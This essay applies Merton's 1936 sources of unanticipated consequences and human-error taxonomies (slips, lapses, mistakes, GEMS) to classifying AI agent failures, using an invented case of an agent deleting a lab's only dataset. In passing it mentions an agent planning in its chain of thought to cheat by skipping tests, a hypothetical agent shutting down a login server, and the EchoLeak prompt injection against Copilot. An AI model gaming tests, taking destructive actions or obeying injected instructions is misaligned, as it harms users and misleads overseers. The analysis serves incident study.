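# Classifying AI agent failures with Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences and with human-error taxonomies

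## AI agents, their failures, and the two ways of sorting them

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages and buy things, and it can get any of these wrong. Investigators who want to learn from these failures need a way to sort them, and two candidate schemes come from the study of human beings. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed the reasons why purposive action has consequences the actor did not anticipate. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists and engineers separately developed a scheme that sorts human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes.

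Suppose that a laboratory's server is nearly full and a researcher tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the folders by size, finds a very large one that nobody has opened for eleven months, deletes it, and reports that the disk now has room. The folder held the only copy of a research dataset. (The case is invented, but it has real relatives. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine whose unintended changes to the system left the computer unusable.)

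The list of commands shows what the agent did here, but not why. Perhaps nothing the agent had read marked the folder as the only copy, or the agent picked the right folder but wrote the wrong path, or it applied a clean-up routine that suits temporary files but not data. Each of these causes needs a different fix, even though the deletion looks the same.

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) complained that earlier researchers had sorted human errors by their outward form, as omissions, commissions or substitutions, which did not help anyone understand the underlying mechanisms. But the British psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, accepts classifying an error by its intention, action, outcome or context, depending on the purpose of the classification. "Deleted the wrong folder" describes an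 action and "lost a dataset" describes an outcome, but neither gives a cause.

Public databases of AI incidents mostly stop at that point. Ezell and colleagues note that two of the main databases draw on news articles, which rarely contain an agent's logs, and that the categories in use cover things like sector, type of harm and stage of development. They cite other researchers' example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. One began with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign, but a coarse taxonomy could classify both as collisions with the same technical cause. Merton's list and the error categories are both attempts to classify why something happened.

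### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. Other components have to turn that text into commands before the disk-space agent can delete anything, and a fault in any of those components can contribute to the loss.

The *instructions* usually consist of a system prompt, which is the developer's standing text about how the agent should behave, and the user's request, here the one about disk space. *Tools* are whatever lets the agent act or look things up, such as a browser, a payment account or, in this case, a command line with permission to delete. Developers call the software that connects the model to the tools *scaffolding*. It combines the instructions into one text and sends that to the model, then extracts the command from the model's output, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the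 model produces a final answer or the software stops the process.

Faults in scaffolding are easy to overlook and can do real damage. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages. The disk-space agent could fail in a similar way if a long folder listing were cut off before the line showing a file named "sole copy, do not delete".

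A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In a long session, the scaffolding may drop or condense older material, so a warning the user gave in the first hour may no longer be in the window by the third.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent plainly stated in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But they also warn that the written reasoning does not always match whatever produced the action. A line such as "this folder looks unused, safe to remove" is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence about the cause of the deletion.

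The *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and tool results. It is the best available record of most agent failures, but it omits much, such as how the developer trained the model or whether the laboratory kept backups.

### Failed tasks, harmful incidents and attacks

Task failure and harm are separate properties. The agent in the invented case freed the disk space but destroyed the data, and a benchmark that measured only free space would have scored the deletion as a success. An agent that found nothing safe to delete, and told the researcher so, would have failed at its task without harming anyone.

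Ezell and colleagues use the definitions of harm from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the researcher had stopped the agent before the deletion, the episode would have been a hazard.

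The size of the harm is weak evidence about its cause. Reason compares someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster with an operator who sets a control wrongly in a nuclear plant, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986. Both errors may be ordinary absent-minded slips, and their consequences depend largely on the surroundings. He observes that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that an enormous loss must have been caused by an equally large blunder. If the laboratory had kept nightly backups, the same deletion, with the same cause, would have taken a few minutes to fix.

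This also matters for the choice of cases. Reason's chapter points out that small deviations are common but come with little information about their context, while accidents are rare but better documented because people investigate them. Published agent failures are probably also skewed towards damaging and embarrassing ones, and a scheme that sorts those well might do worse on everyday failures.

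Not every bad outcome involves an error by the agent. Reason's working definition limits errors to planned activities that miss their goal "without the intervention of some chance agency" (from a later book, quoted in Darby's *Error Messages*, 2014). If the disk had burned out during the clean-up, the data would be gone, but the agent would not have made an error. The definition also leaves open whose goal counts when an agent acts on a request. The deletion did what the researcher literally asked, so it was an error only if the goal includes the researcher's unspoken wish to keep the data.

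A deliberate attack by an outsider is another kind of failure, because someone intended the result. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. This technique is called *prompt injection*, and it places commands in material that the agent will read while working. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and followed the hidden commands anyway.

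Merton and the error researchers both start from an actor whose actions don't turn out as intended. Neither scheme fits the attacker's part in a successful attack, because the attacker got the intended result. Either scheme may still help explain why the agent complied, but the investigator has to separate out the attacker's contribution first.

### Where the two schemes come from

Merton was a young American sociologist when he published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He wanted to explain systematically why social action in general, including government plans and policies, so often has consequences that nobody foresaw. He worked from social theory and illustrative examples rather than a collection of cases. His sources of unanticipated consequences include ignorance, error, and a concern with the immediate result so strong that people don't consider any others.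 Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes these sources as cognitive limits on correct anticipation and reports near-unanimous agreement that the article launched the sociological debate on the subject. An encyclopedia article at Econlib calls it the first and most complete analysis of unintended consequences.

The error categories grew out of the study of everyday mistakes. Reason dated his interest in them to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he spooned cat food into the teapot while a hungry cat howled at him. He later recruited staff and students to keep diaries of "actions not as planned", and in 1982 he published *Absent Minded?* with Klara Mycielska (Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues, 2026, *James Reason*). In the last chapter of *Absent Minded?*, they argued that the errors leading up to catastrophes such as the 1977 runway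 collision at Tenerife look much like the ones people make at home.

Norman, at the University of California, San Diego, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from sources that included Reason's studies and reports of pilot error. In one example, a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the more familiar route and arrives home without fish. Norman wanted a theory of how an intention turns into action, and he deliberately left out errors of decision-making and problem-solving. For his own collection, he wanted each slip recorded immediately after it happened, along with what the person had been thinking and how the slip was discovered.

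The third contributor, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, came from heavy industry. He worked at an atomic energy laboratory, where he had helped design a reactor control room, according to the Surfing Complexity blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976) cites reviews in which the human element had a major role in 70% of major system failures and accidents. Rasmussen suspected that operators in an emergency keep to procedures that work well in normal conditions, and he did not think that isolated laboratory experiments could capture this. So he had people talk aloud while they did their real jobs. Some were operators starting up power stations, and others were maintenance technicians looking for faults in electronic equipment. He and a colleague analysed 40 records from the technicians in detail. The operators said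 little about how they processed information, except when something unfamiliar came up.

Rasmussen's 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* set out three levels of performance: automatic routine, the use of stored rules, and reasoning about a situation for which no rule is ready. It was meant to help designers of hazardous plants predict what operators would do in rare events, including events the designers had not foreseen. In *Human Error* (1990), a book for psychologists and reliability engineers, Reason matched the error types to Rasmussen's levels. After Chernobyl, where operators had knowingly continued outside safe procedure, he also included *violations*, which are deliberate departures from a rule.

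Ezell and colleagues borrow from human-factors research in their framework for AI agent incidents, but no published study appears to classify agent failures by Merton's categories. Placing an agent's failure under one of his headings is therefore new analysis, supported only by the argument given for it.

### Four criteria for sorting better

Both schemes will label the lost dataset. We need a standard to say that one sorts agent failures better than the other, and four standards are worth distinguishing.

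*Coverage* is the share of recorded failures that fit one of a scheme's labels. Only labels that name a cause should count, because adding an "other" label would give any scheme full coverage.

The categories should also *exclude each other*, so that one cause does not fit equally well under two headings. A case can still have more than one label. Norman held that most slips have several causes, and an agent that both misread a listing and followed a bad rule should get two labels. Some overlap may do little harm, since Ezell and colleagues accept some blurring between their own categories and advise analysts to put a factor wherever it best helps them find a fix.

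*Agreement between classifiers* means that people who sort the same traces independently choose the same labels. The raw percentage of matching labels overstates a scheme's reliability, because two people choosing between two labels by coin toss will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Last, *different labels should lead to different remedies*. If the loss came from missing information, the laboratory might mark which folders have no backup. If it came from a wrong path in the command, checking the path before deletion would help more. The test applies only to remedies that depend on knowing the cause. A nightly backup would have limited the damage in either case, so it cannot help in choosing between schemes.

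These standards conflict. A scheme whose only label was "the agent did something wrong" would cover every agent error and produce perfect agreement, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent errors. More specific labels point to more specific repairs, but they require an investigator to know more about why the agent acted, which is the hardest part of a failure to determine from a trace.

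## Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences

Early in his 1936 article, Merton defines his subject, purposive action, as conduct that involves motives and therefore a choice between alternatives. This excludes reflexes such as the knee jerk. He takes people's purposes as given and doesn't ask where their motives come from.

The aim of the action need not be clear. Merton suspected that most aims are hazy, and he pointed out that people carry on with habits without thinking about their original purpose. The action also need not be rational, in the sense of using the best means to the end. Merton distinguished rationality from success, since someone can choose the option most likely to work, given the evidence, and still fail, or follow a foolish hunch and succeed. So the loss of the laboratory's dataset in the invented disk-space case doesn't prove that the agent chose badly.

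An agent easily fits part of this definition. The disk-space agent had alternatives, since it could have compressed the folder, moved it elsewhere or asked the researcher. It is harder to say whether it had motives, but Merton takes purposes as given, so an investigator can start from the task the user set. Merton thought formal organisations gave sociologists better material than scattered individuals because they usually state their purposes and procedures. An agent's system prompt and the user's request are a similar written record of the purpose people gave the agent. That purpose may not be the one that guided it, and Merton warned that an actor's real purpose is hard to establish.

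Strictly speaking, the consequences of an action are only the parts of the outcome that would not have happened without it. Merton noted that in practice they come from the action and the circumstances together. For example, the laboratory lost its data because the agent deleted a folder and nobody had made a copy.

Merton insisted that unanticipated consequences can be welcome. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer science researchers think about the side effects of their work, describes his term as covering both desirable and undesirable outcomes. It distinguishes the term from the now more common "unintended", which can include results that the actor foresaw. If the agent's clean-up happened to make a slow nightly search run faster, that would also be an unanticipated consequence, but investigators of failures see only the unwelcome ones.

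### Ignorance and chance

What people know sets the most obvious limit on what they can foresee. Merton broke this limit down into several different problems.

One is that knowledge of human affairs mostly consists of statistical associations. The same act, repeated, leads to a range of results, and knowing the range, or even the odds, does not tell anyone which result will follow this time. Merton traced the difficulty to the way people group their experiences. They expect the future to resemble the past because they have put certain acts and situations in one category, but the members of a category always differ, and sometimes the difference decides the outcome. Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, singles out this passage as a better statement of a point he had recently made himself about the limits of learning from history. (Merton had served on the committee for his dissertation.)

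Suppose the disk-space agent has good reason to believe that 98% of folders untouched for eleven months are disposable. If it deletes one such folder, it will probably do no harm. If it deletes fifty, and each folder's importance is independent of the others', the probability that at least one of them mattered is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The agent's belief is correct in both cases, but the agent can't use it to tell which folders matter.

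Merton reserved the phrase "chance consequences" for outcomes that depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could predict them. General principles help little, because even a rough prediction would require exact knowledge of a great many particular facts. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré on how small differences in starting conditions can produce very large differences in the result. For example, an agent might delete a temporary file at the one moment when a backup program, running late after a network fault, needs to read it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophical paper about AI systems, likewise describes how a system's training, the setting in which people use it, a user's input and an infrastructure constraint can combine in a way that no designer anticipated and produce a result that nobody intended.

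Merton thought that chance, which covers what nobody could conceivably have known, should "perhaps" be kept separate from ignorance, where the actor lacks knowledge that could be obtained. If a text file in the next folder recorded that the dataset had no copy, and the agent never opened the file, the agent was ignorant. The collision with the late backup was chance, because the agent had no tool that showed which files other programs were about to read. If somebody installed one, an agent that didn't consult it would be ignorant, so the distinction depends partly on the equipment available.

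People also act on knowledge they know to be incomplete, because they can't wait for more. Merton cited the economist Frank Knight's observation that we usually act on opinion and estimate rather than scientific knowledge. According to Merton, people who must act immediately, or think they must, are usually ignorant of some part of the situation. An agent that reads a warning of imminent disk failure may delete files before checking whether the warning still applies, even if it is a day old and the researcher has already dealt with it.

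Even when there is no hurry, finding out takes time and energy that have other uses. Merton remarked that an economy of social engineers would be no more practicable than an economy of laundrymen. He criticised people who prized action so highly that they put almost no effort into learning, but he conceded that waiting for certainty is often not worth it and can, as with Hamlet, prevent any action. Checking 4,000 folders for second copies might take the disk-space agent more computing than the files are worth. If it stops checking and then loses something, its ignorance results from a sensible decision, and the obvious repair is to make the check take less computing.

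Merton accepted that sheer ignorance accounts for some unforeseen results, but he complained in a footnote that most discussions of the subject explained all of them this way. The claim that we would have foreseen a result if we had known enough is a tautology, because "enough" here just means "enough to foresee it". It therefore doesn't explain why any particular result was unforeseen.

The same mistake is easy to make with agents, because a developer can always give an agent more text to read. "The agent lacked sufficient context" is an empty finding until the investigator names the missing fact and shows where the agent could have found it. The investigator should also have some reason to think the agent would have acted differently if it had known the fact. If the agent had read that the folder was the only copy and deleted it anyway, ignorance of that fact would be the wrong diagnosis.

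### Error

Merton thought error was perhaps as pervasive as ignorance. It can enter at any phase of an action, and he named four, each of which the disk-space agent could get wrong:

- *Appraising the present situation.* The agent misreads the folder listing and takes the dataset for temporary files.
- *Inferring the future situation.* It sees correctly that nobody has opened the folder for eleven months, and wrongly concludes that nobody will need it again.
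- *Choosing a course of action.* It recognises that somebody may need the folder later, but picks permanent deletion over a move to cheaper storage.
- *Executing the action.* It means to delete a different folder and writes the wrong path.

Merton said more about habit than about execution. Habit rests on the assumption that whatever worked before will work again. The assumption is usually right, which is why people form habits. But with repetition the action becomes automatic, and the person stops noticing that it suited particular circumstances. Merton compared this to the rigidity of social organisations, which often prevents them from satisfying new wants. A person with rigid habits may fail to satisfy even the old wants once the surroundings change. An agent that always frees space by emptying any folder called "tmp" would do well until a researcher kept her results in one, and then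 it would delete them.

An actor may also consider only some of the features that matter. Merton described a range from simple neglect (a lack of thoroughness) to pathological obsession, in which the person refuses or is unable to consider certain parts of the problem. The disk-space agent would show simple neglect if it compared folders by size and date but never checked what kind of files they held.

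Merton's last kind of error is wishful distortion. Emotional involvement gives people a false picture of their situation and its likely course, and they act on that picture. The closest equivalent in an agent may be reasoning such as "the lab surely has a backup" when nothing in the trace supports it. An investigator can see the unsupported belief but not whether anything like emotion produced it, so it is safer to record only the belief.

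The article gives no explicit rule for telling ignorance from error, and the two are hard to separate when past experience misleads someone. Merton's discussion of ignorance covers differences between supposedly similar cases, while his discussion of error covers the assumption that what worked before will work again. One workable reading is that an actor is ignorant if the available information could not have revealed the difference, and in error if the actor misread or disregarded information that could have. On this reading, the agent was ignorant if the scaffolding cut off the "sole copy" warning, but made an error if it received the warning and passed over it.

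### Interest and basic values

Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest". The actor wants the foreseen, immediate result of an act so much that he does not consider its other results. The interest may be anything from a bodily need to a cultural value.

Three of Merton's examples involve people who made no mistake, and in one of them the unintended result was good. The first is a fanciful story from the philosopher Giambattista Vico, in which men carried their mates into caves to satisfy their desires out of God's sight and so founded the family without meaning to. The second is Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit but is led by an "invisible hand" to raise the income of the whole society. The third is couples who practise birth control for economic reasons and thereby change the make-up of families and, in large numbers, the growth of the population.

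Merton observed that a very intense interest tends to bias people's calculation or prevent it, even though satisfying an interest seems to require careful calculation. The action can then be rational for the one goal but irrational for other things the person values. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill by six o'clock, and the agent switches off the most expensive server, which handles customer logins. The bill falls, as the agent foresaw, but no customer can log in.

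Later readers differ over whether the actor ignores other consequences on purpose. Econlib's article describes someone who wants the intended result so badly that he deliberately ignores any others. Its example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which since 1962 has required proof that drugs are effective as well as safe. The article argues that the resulting delays cause deaths, and that regulators and legislators now foresee this and accept it. A consequence that regulators foresee is not unanticipated, so the example falls outside Merton's subject. Muller also writes of purposefully ignoring effects, but he calls the process "structured inattention", in which the urgency of a present interest narrows what the actor treats as relevant. That is closer to Merton, who required only that concern with the immediate result exclude consideration of other results.

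This difference determines how to classify the agent that switched off the server. If the agent acknowledged in its chain of thought that customers would lose access but gave priority to cutting the bill, it probably anticipated the consequence, and the case falls outside Merton's list. If customers don't appear in its chain of thought, immediacy of interest is a candidate, but so is simple neglect. To choose interest, the investigator needs some evidence that the pressure to cut the bill caused the omission. It would help to find, for instance, that the agent normally checks what a server does when it has no deadline.

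Merton considered *basic values* superficially similar to interest but different in theory. The actor does not consider further consequences because some fundamental value seems to make the action necessary. An actor driven by interest wants a particular result, whereas one driven by basic values wants to do a duty whatever the result. Merton allowed interests to include cultural values, so a concern with such values could fall under either source. To classify it, the investigator has to ask whether the actor was pursuing an outcome or obeying a requirement.

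Merton's example came from the sociologist Max Weber's study of the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and consumed little as a religious duty, and the wealth they built up as a result weakened their ascetic way of life. Merton thought this pattern was general. When people act on a value, the effects spread into areas of life they ignored and then affect the value itself, so they may end up renouncing it.

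A hospital might instruct an agent never to keep personal information for longer than a task requires. The agent prints the day's meal labels and then deletes the only copy of the list of patients' allergies. Unlike the server agent, it was not pursuing an immediate gain, and its reasoning refers only to the rule. If the staff switched the privacy rule off in exasperation, the case would also repeat Weber's pattern. The fit is still looser than for ignorance or error, because Merton wrote of a *felt* necessity. An investigator can show that an agent gave an instruction priority over everything else, but that does not show that the agent felt anything.

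### Predictions that change what they predict

Merton's last source is public prediction, a problem he considered peculiar to human conduct. A public prediction becomes a new element in the situation, and people who hear it may act in ways that prove it wrong. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without affecting its orbit. But when Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated and the masses increasingly poor, socialist agitation helped workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the developments he had forecast. All forecasting assumes that other things will stay equal, and publishing the forecast can make that assumption false. In Econlib's example, warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation helped to spur agricultural research that has so far prevented it.

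Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, reused the comet but turned to the opposite case, in which a false belief makes itself true. In his invented example, a sound bank called the Last National collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. A footnote calls the earlier, self-defeating kind the "suicidal prophecy" and refers readers to the 1936 article. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls the suicidal prophecy the mirror image of the self-fulfilling one and says it has attracted little attention. *This Week's Citation Classic*, a 1980 commentary on Merton's work, describes the self-fulfilling prophecy as a special type of recurrent unanticipated consequence.

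An agent's prediction can prevent or hasten the outcome it predicts. Suppose an office agent tracks supplies and tells staff that the printer paper will run out on Friday. If they print less, the paper lasts. If everyone takes a spare packet, the cupboard is empty by Wednesday. In both cases, the agent may have reasoned correctly from its records and left out only the effect of its own message.

This source applies only when an audience hears the prediction and responds to it, so it is irrelevant to many agent failures. The disk-space agent, working alone on a server, could not fail in this way unless a person or another agent acted on one of its forecasts. Merton limited the effect to human conduct and had no reason to consider an audience of agents.

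### Five sources or six

Merton did not number his list from one to five. He called error the second factor and interest the third, introduced basic values by comparison with interest, and then added predictions as "one other circumstance". Counting the headings gives five, which is also Econlib's total. Muller mentions "several" sources but describes only ignorance, error and interest.

The summary of Mica's 2015 paper says there are five sources but lists six, with complexity as a separate item between ignorance and error. Complexity probably comes from Merton's remarks on chance, where he attributed some unanticipated consequences to circumstances too complex and numerous to predict and suggested separating these cases from ignorance. Mica's *Sociology as Analysis of the Unintended* (2018) again lists complexity alongside ignorance and error, this time as part of the conventional account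 of unintended consequences.

No later author has settled how to classify the sources of unanticipated consequences. Mica reviewed the literature and found that sociologists had accepted Merton's classification, extended it, incorporated it into their own work, changed its subject, or dropped it for someone else's. They seldom referred to one another's refinements, so these did not accumulate.

When classifying agent failures, giving chance its own label matters more than the total number of sources, because a laboratory can supply a missing fact but can only guard in general ways against an unpredictable combination of circumstances. Using five headings, with chance marked separately under ignorance, preserves this distinction and remains consistent with Merton's text.

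### Several factors in one case

Merton held that an analyst can separate the sources, but that they do not occur alone and none explains a concrete case by itself. When he discussed lack of knowledge as the only barrier to foresight, he presented this as a simplifying assumption. Assigning each failure to exactly one source would therefore be a mistake.

The disk-space case shows how the factors can combine. The folder had no note about copies, so the agent did not know whether other copies existed (ignorance). It applied a routine that had worked on temporary files and considered only how many gigabytes each deletion would free (error, in the form of habit). The researcher may also have called the job urgent, leading the agent to act before it had looked around (immediacy of interest). A change in any one of these factors might have saved the data.

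Such a case needs several labels, but the same evidence can support more than one of them. If the agent's reasoning never mentions backups, the omission is consistent with ignorance, neglect and immediacy of interest, and a lenient investigator could apply all three to almost any case. Under a stricter rule, investigators would assign a factor only when they have some reason to believe the outcome would have been different without it. An urgent request would then count as a cause of the lost dataset only if the agent would probably have checked for a copy with more time.

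## Slips, lapses, mistakes and the three levels of performance

Merton included execution among the phases in which an action can go wrong, but said little about it. The psychologists who studied everyday errors in the 1970s started with execution. A man who spoons cat food into the teapot knows how to make tea and wants some, so ignorance and poor judgement explain little of his error. Reason and Norman had to distinguish this kind of failure from cases where someone carries out a bad plan perfectly.

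### Reason's definition and his three questions

Reason defines an error as a planned activity that fails to achieve its goal, unless the failure was due to chance. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris, an example Darby repeats, has therefore made no error. Luck can also make a bad performance succeed. If a golfer slices the ball into a tree and it bounces onto the green, Reason would hardly call the performance correct, but his definition doesn't count it as an error because the ball reached the green. An investigator who looks only at failures will miss the bad shot.

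In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors with three questions, which an investigator can take in order:

1. *Did the person intend to act?* If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. *Did the actions go as planned?* If not, the person made a slip or a lapse.
3. *Did the actions achieve the desired outcome?* If not, the person probably made a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate.

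A slip is an error made while carrying out a plan. A lapse is a failure of memory in which the person has forgotten all or part of the plan by the time they should act on it. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse if she forgot it, but not if she was busy with another patient. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for someone with kidney disease has made a mistake, because he wrote the dose he intended and that dose was wrong.

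The investigator has to know what the person meant to do. If the first physician had believed that 5 milligrams was the right dose, the prescription and the harm to the patient would have been the same. But the error would have been a mistake, and a reminder to check the decimal point would not have prevented it.

Omissions are especially hard to classify as slips, lapses or mistakes, because a step can drop out at any stage of an action. Reason's stages are forming the plan, storing the intention, executing it and monitoring progress. A woman who comes home to find a letter still on the hall table may never have planned to post it on that trip, may have forgotten the plan, or may have left out that one errand while doing the others. Because omissions can arise at every stage, Reason expected them to be the most frequent type of error. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown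 of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) reports that they made up the largest single category of human problems in nuclear plant operations.

### Rasmussen's three levels of control

Rasmussen's levels apply to successful work as well as to errors. He distinguished them by how people control what they are doing.

At the *skill-based* level, a person forms an intention, and practised routines carry it out without conscious attention. Riding a bicycle is one of Rasmussen's examples. Most rapid movements are too fast for *feedback* control, in which a person senses a deviation and corrects it. People instead use *feedforward* control, generating the pattern of movement in advance from an internal model of their surroundings. Conscious control at this level tends to be general, such as telling oneself to be careful because the road is slippery.

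At the *rule-based* level, the situation is familiar, and a stored rule of the form "if this indication appears, do that" selects the routines. People may learn the rule from experience, a colleague or a recipe, or may have worked it out on an earlier occasion. They often don't think about the goal, because recognising the situation is enough to trigger the rule. Rasmussen compares the way people acquire rules to the survival of the fittest, since they keep the rules that worked. The weakness of these rules is that they usually reflect how the surroundings behaved in the past.

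When no rule fits, control moves to the *knowledge-based* level. The person states the goal explicitly and tests different plans against it, either by trial and error or in her head with a *mental model*, an understanding of how the parts of the system affect one another. Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen (1983)*, describes this as something to avoid where possible because it takes so much time.

A driver might use all three levels on one journey. She steers by practised skill, follows a diversion by obeying the signs, and, when the signs run out, reasons about where the river and the motorway lie. She keeps steering while she reasons. Rasmussen stressed that the levels interact and are not alternatives.

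He also admitted that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance is not quite distinct, since it depends on a person's training and attention. One guide, which Smith calls the acid test, is that people can report the rules they use but cannot describe how they control a skilled movement.

The same instrument reading can have a different role at each level. Rasmussen calls it a *signal* when it continuously guides movement, a *sign* when it triggers a stored rule, and a *symbol* when someone uses it to reason about how the system works. He illustrated the difficulty of moving from signs to symbols with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. One operator told Congress that he had taken a high gauge reading to mean the system held too much water. He had interpreted the gauge by the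 emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. No procedure existed for this accident, but another operator said that the crew had considered several and "were still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

### GEMS, from routine to reasoning and back

Reason named his pairing of error types and levels the Generic Error-Modelling System, or GEMS. He needed more than a division between slips and mistakes because some errors had features of both. King Saud University's *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on GEMS, includes an example from the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in 1979.

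An operator there meant to close two valves but closed four, which shut off the natural circulation of water to the core. This was clearly a slip. The operators then read the water level in the ring-shaped space outside the core shroud and took it for the level inside. The two levels were usually the same, but the closed valves had made them differ. A low-water alarm sounded three minutes into the event and kept sounding, but nobody discovered the error until 30 minutes later.

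The misreading was a mistake, because the operators had misjudged the state of the plant. It also resembled a slip, because they had fallen back on an assumption that was nearly always right. Reason divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones to account for such cases.

GEMS arranges the levels in a sequence. Suppose a woman making tea fills the kettle, switches it on and reaches for a cup, all out of habit. From time to time she checks her progress. Johnson writes in *GEMS* that such a check covers whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. If she fails to check, she may pour boiling water into a pot with no tea in it. A check at the wrong moment can also cause an error. If she stops mid-routine to work out where she is, she may get the answer wrong and then skip or repeat a step.

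Suppose she does check and notices that the kettle is silent. She now has a problem, and she first tries to solve it at the rule-based level by looking for a pattern she recognises. One rule takes her from the situation to a diagnosis (a silent kettle is probably unplugged), and another from the diagnosis to a remedy (push the plug in). If that doesn't work, she tries the next familiar pattern, perhaps a faulty socket. Reason describes human beings as "furious pattern matchers", so she will probably repeat this loop several times before she tries anything more demanding.

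When she has no more rules to try, she has to reason from what she knows about the wiring. The fridge has gone quiet too, so the fault is probably in something both appliances share. She finds a tripped circuit breaker, and because she has a rule for that, she is back at the rule-based level. She resets the breaker and returns to the routine of making tea.

GEMS treats slips and lapses mainly as failures of monitoring, which happen before the person notices a problem. It treats both kinds of mistake as failures of problem-solving, which happen afterwards. This timing is only approximate when someone moves between levels as often as the tea-maker does. If she correctly worked out that the breaker had tripped but then flipped the wrong switch, she would have made a slip while solving a problem.

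### How each level fails

*Capture by a stronger habit* is the best-known failure of skill-based performance. Norman explains it with *schemas*, organised units of stored knowledge that can direct an action. An intention activates one large schema, which activates smaller ones for the parts of the task. Each smaller schema takes over when the situation matches its conditions well enough, so a well-practised routine can start in a situation that only resembles its usual one. One person in Norman's collection, who had recently played cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King".

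Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits that intrude in this way. These intrusions are more likely when a new goal or a change in the surroundings requires someone to depart from routine. In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker.

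*Omission after an interruption* happens because people lose their place. An airline captain called for the checklist before take-off, but a problem with the flight attendants' call chime interrupted it. The first officer noticed that the flaps were not set only after the aircraft began climbing sluggishly. Sometimes people forget their intention but continue the routine. One of Norman's informants ended up staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there.

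At the rule-based level, people often *misapply a good rule*. In Reason's example, a family doctor assumes during a flu epidemic that a feverish child has flu. This rule is usually right, but the doctor applies it to a child with meningitis because he misses the signs that it doesn't hold. King Saud University's slides list several circumstances behind such mistakes, including the first exception to a general rule, information overload and the strength a rule has gained from past success.

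People can also apply a *bad rule*. A technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. This habit was wrong in itself, so he would have needed to unlearn it, whereas the doctor only needed to learn when his otherwise sound assumption about flu fails.

Reason calls many skill-based and rule-based errors *strong but wrong*. The person gives a frequent, familiar response that doesn't suit the occasion. Reason demonstrates this with a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. The last question asks for the name of the white of an egg, and the vast majority of people reply "yolk". They know what a yolk is, but the rhyme has primed them, the word is strongly associated with eggs, and the correct answer, "albumin", is a rare word.

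Reason thinks one principle lies behind nearly all errors. When something such as inattention, forgetting, missing knowledge or ambiguous evidence leaves a mental process *under-specified*, the mind falls back on whatever has been frequent and useful in similar circumstances. This is usually a sensible way to guess. It also helps explain why errors take recurrent forms, and why the same situation can lead different people to make the same error.

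Knowledge-based mistakes are harder to predict because people have no established response. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, and their *mental model* may be biased or incomplete. In Reason's example, a junior doctor fails to reduce the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease because he doesn't realize that such patients need less. His model of how the body handles the drug is incomplete, but his reasoning may be sound, so the label evidently covers missing knowledge as well as faulty reasoning. King Saud University's slides also list biases such as overconfidence and attending mainly to evidence that confirms existing beliefs, along with difficulty judging exponential growth.

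Error counts can mislead people about how dangerous each level is. People make more skill-based and rule-based errors than knowledge-based ones, but they also have far more opportunities to make them. Suppose a technician performs 10,000 routine actions in a month and makes 20 slips, and also tackles 10 unfamiliar faults and gets 4 wrong. She makes five times as many slips as knowledge-based mistakes, but her error rate is 0.2% for the routine actions and 40% for the unfamiliar faults. GEMS likewise predicts fewer errors in total at the knowledge-based level, but a higher error rate.

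### Why the two distinctions are not the same

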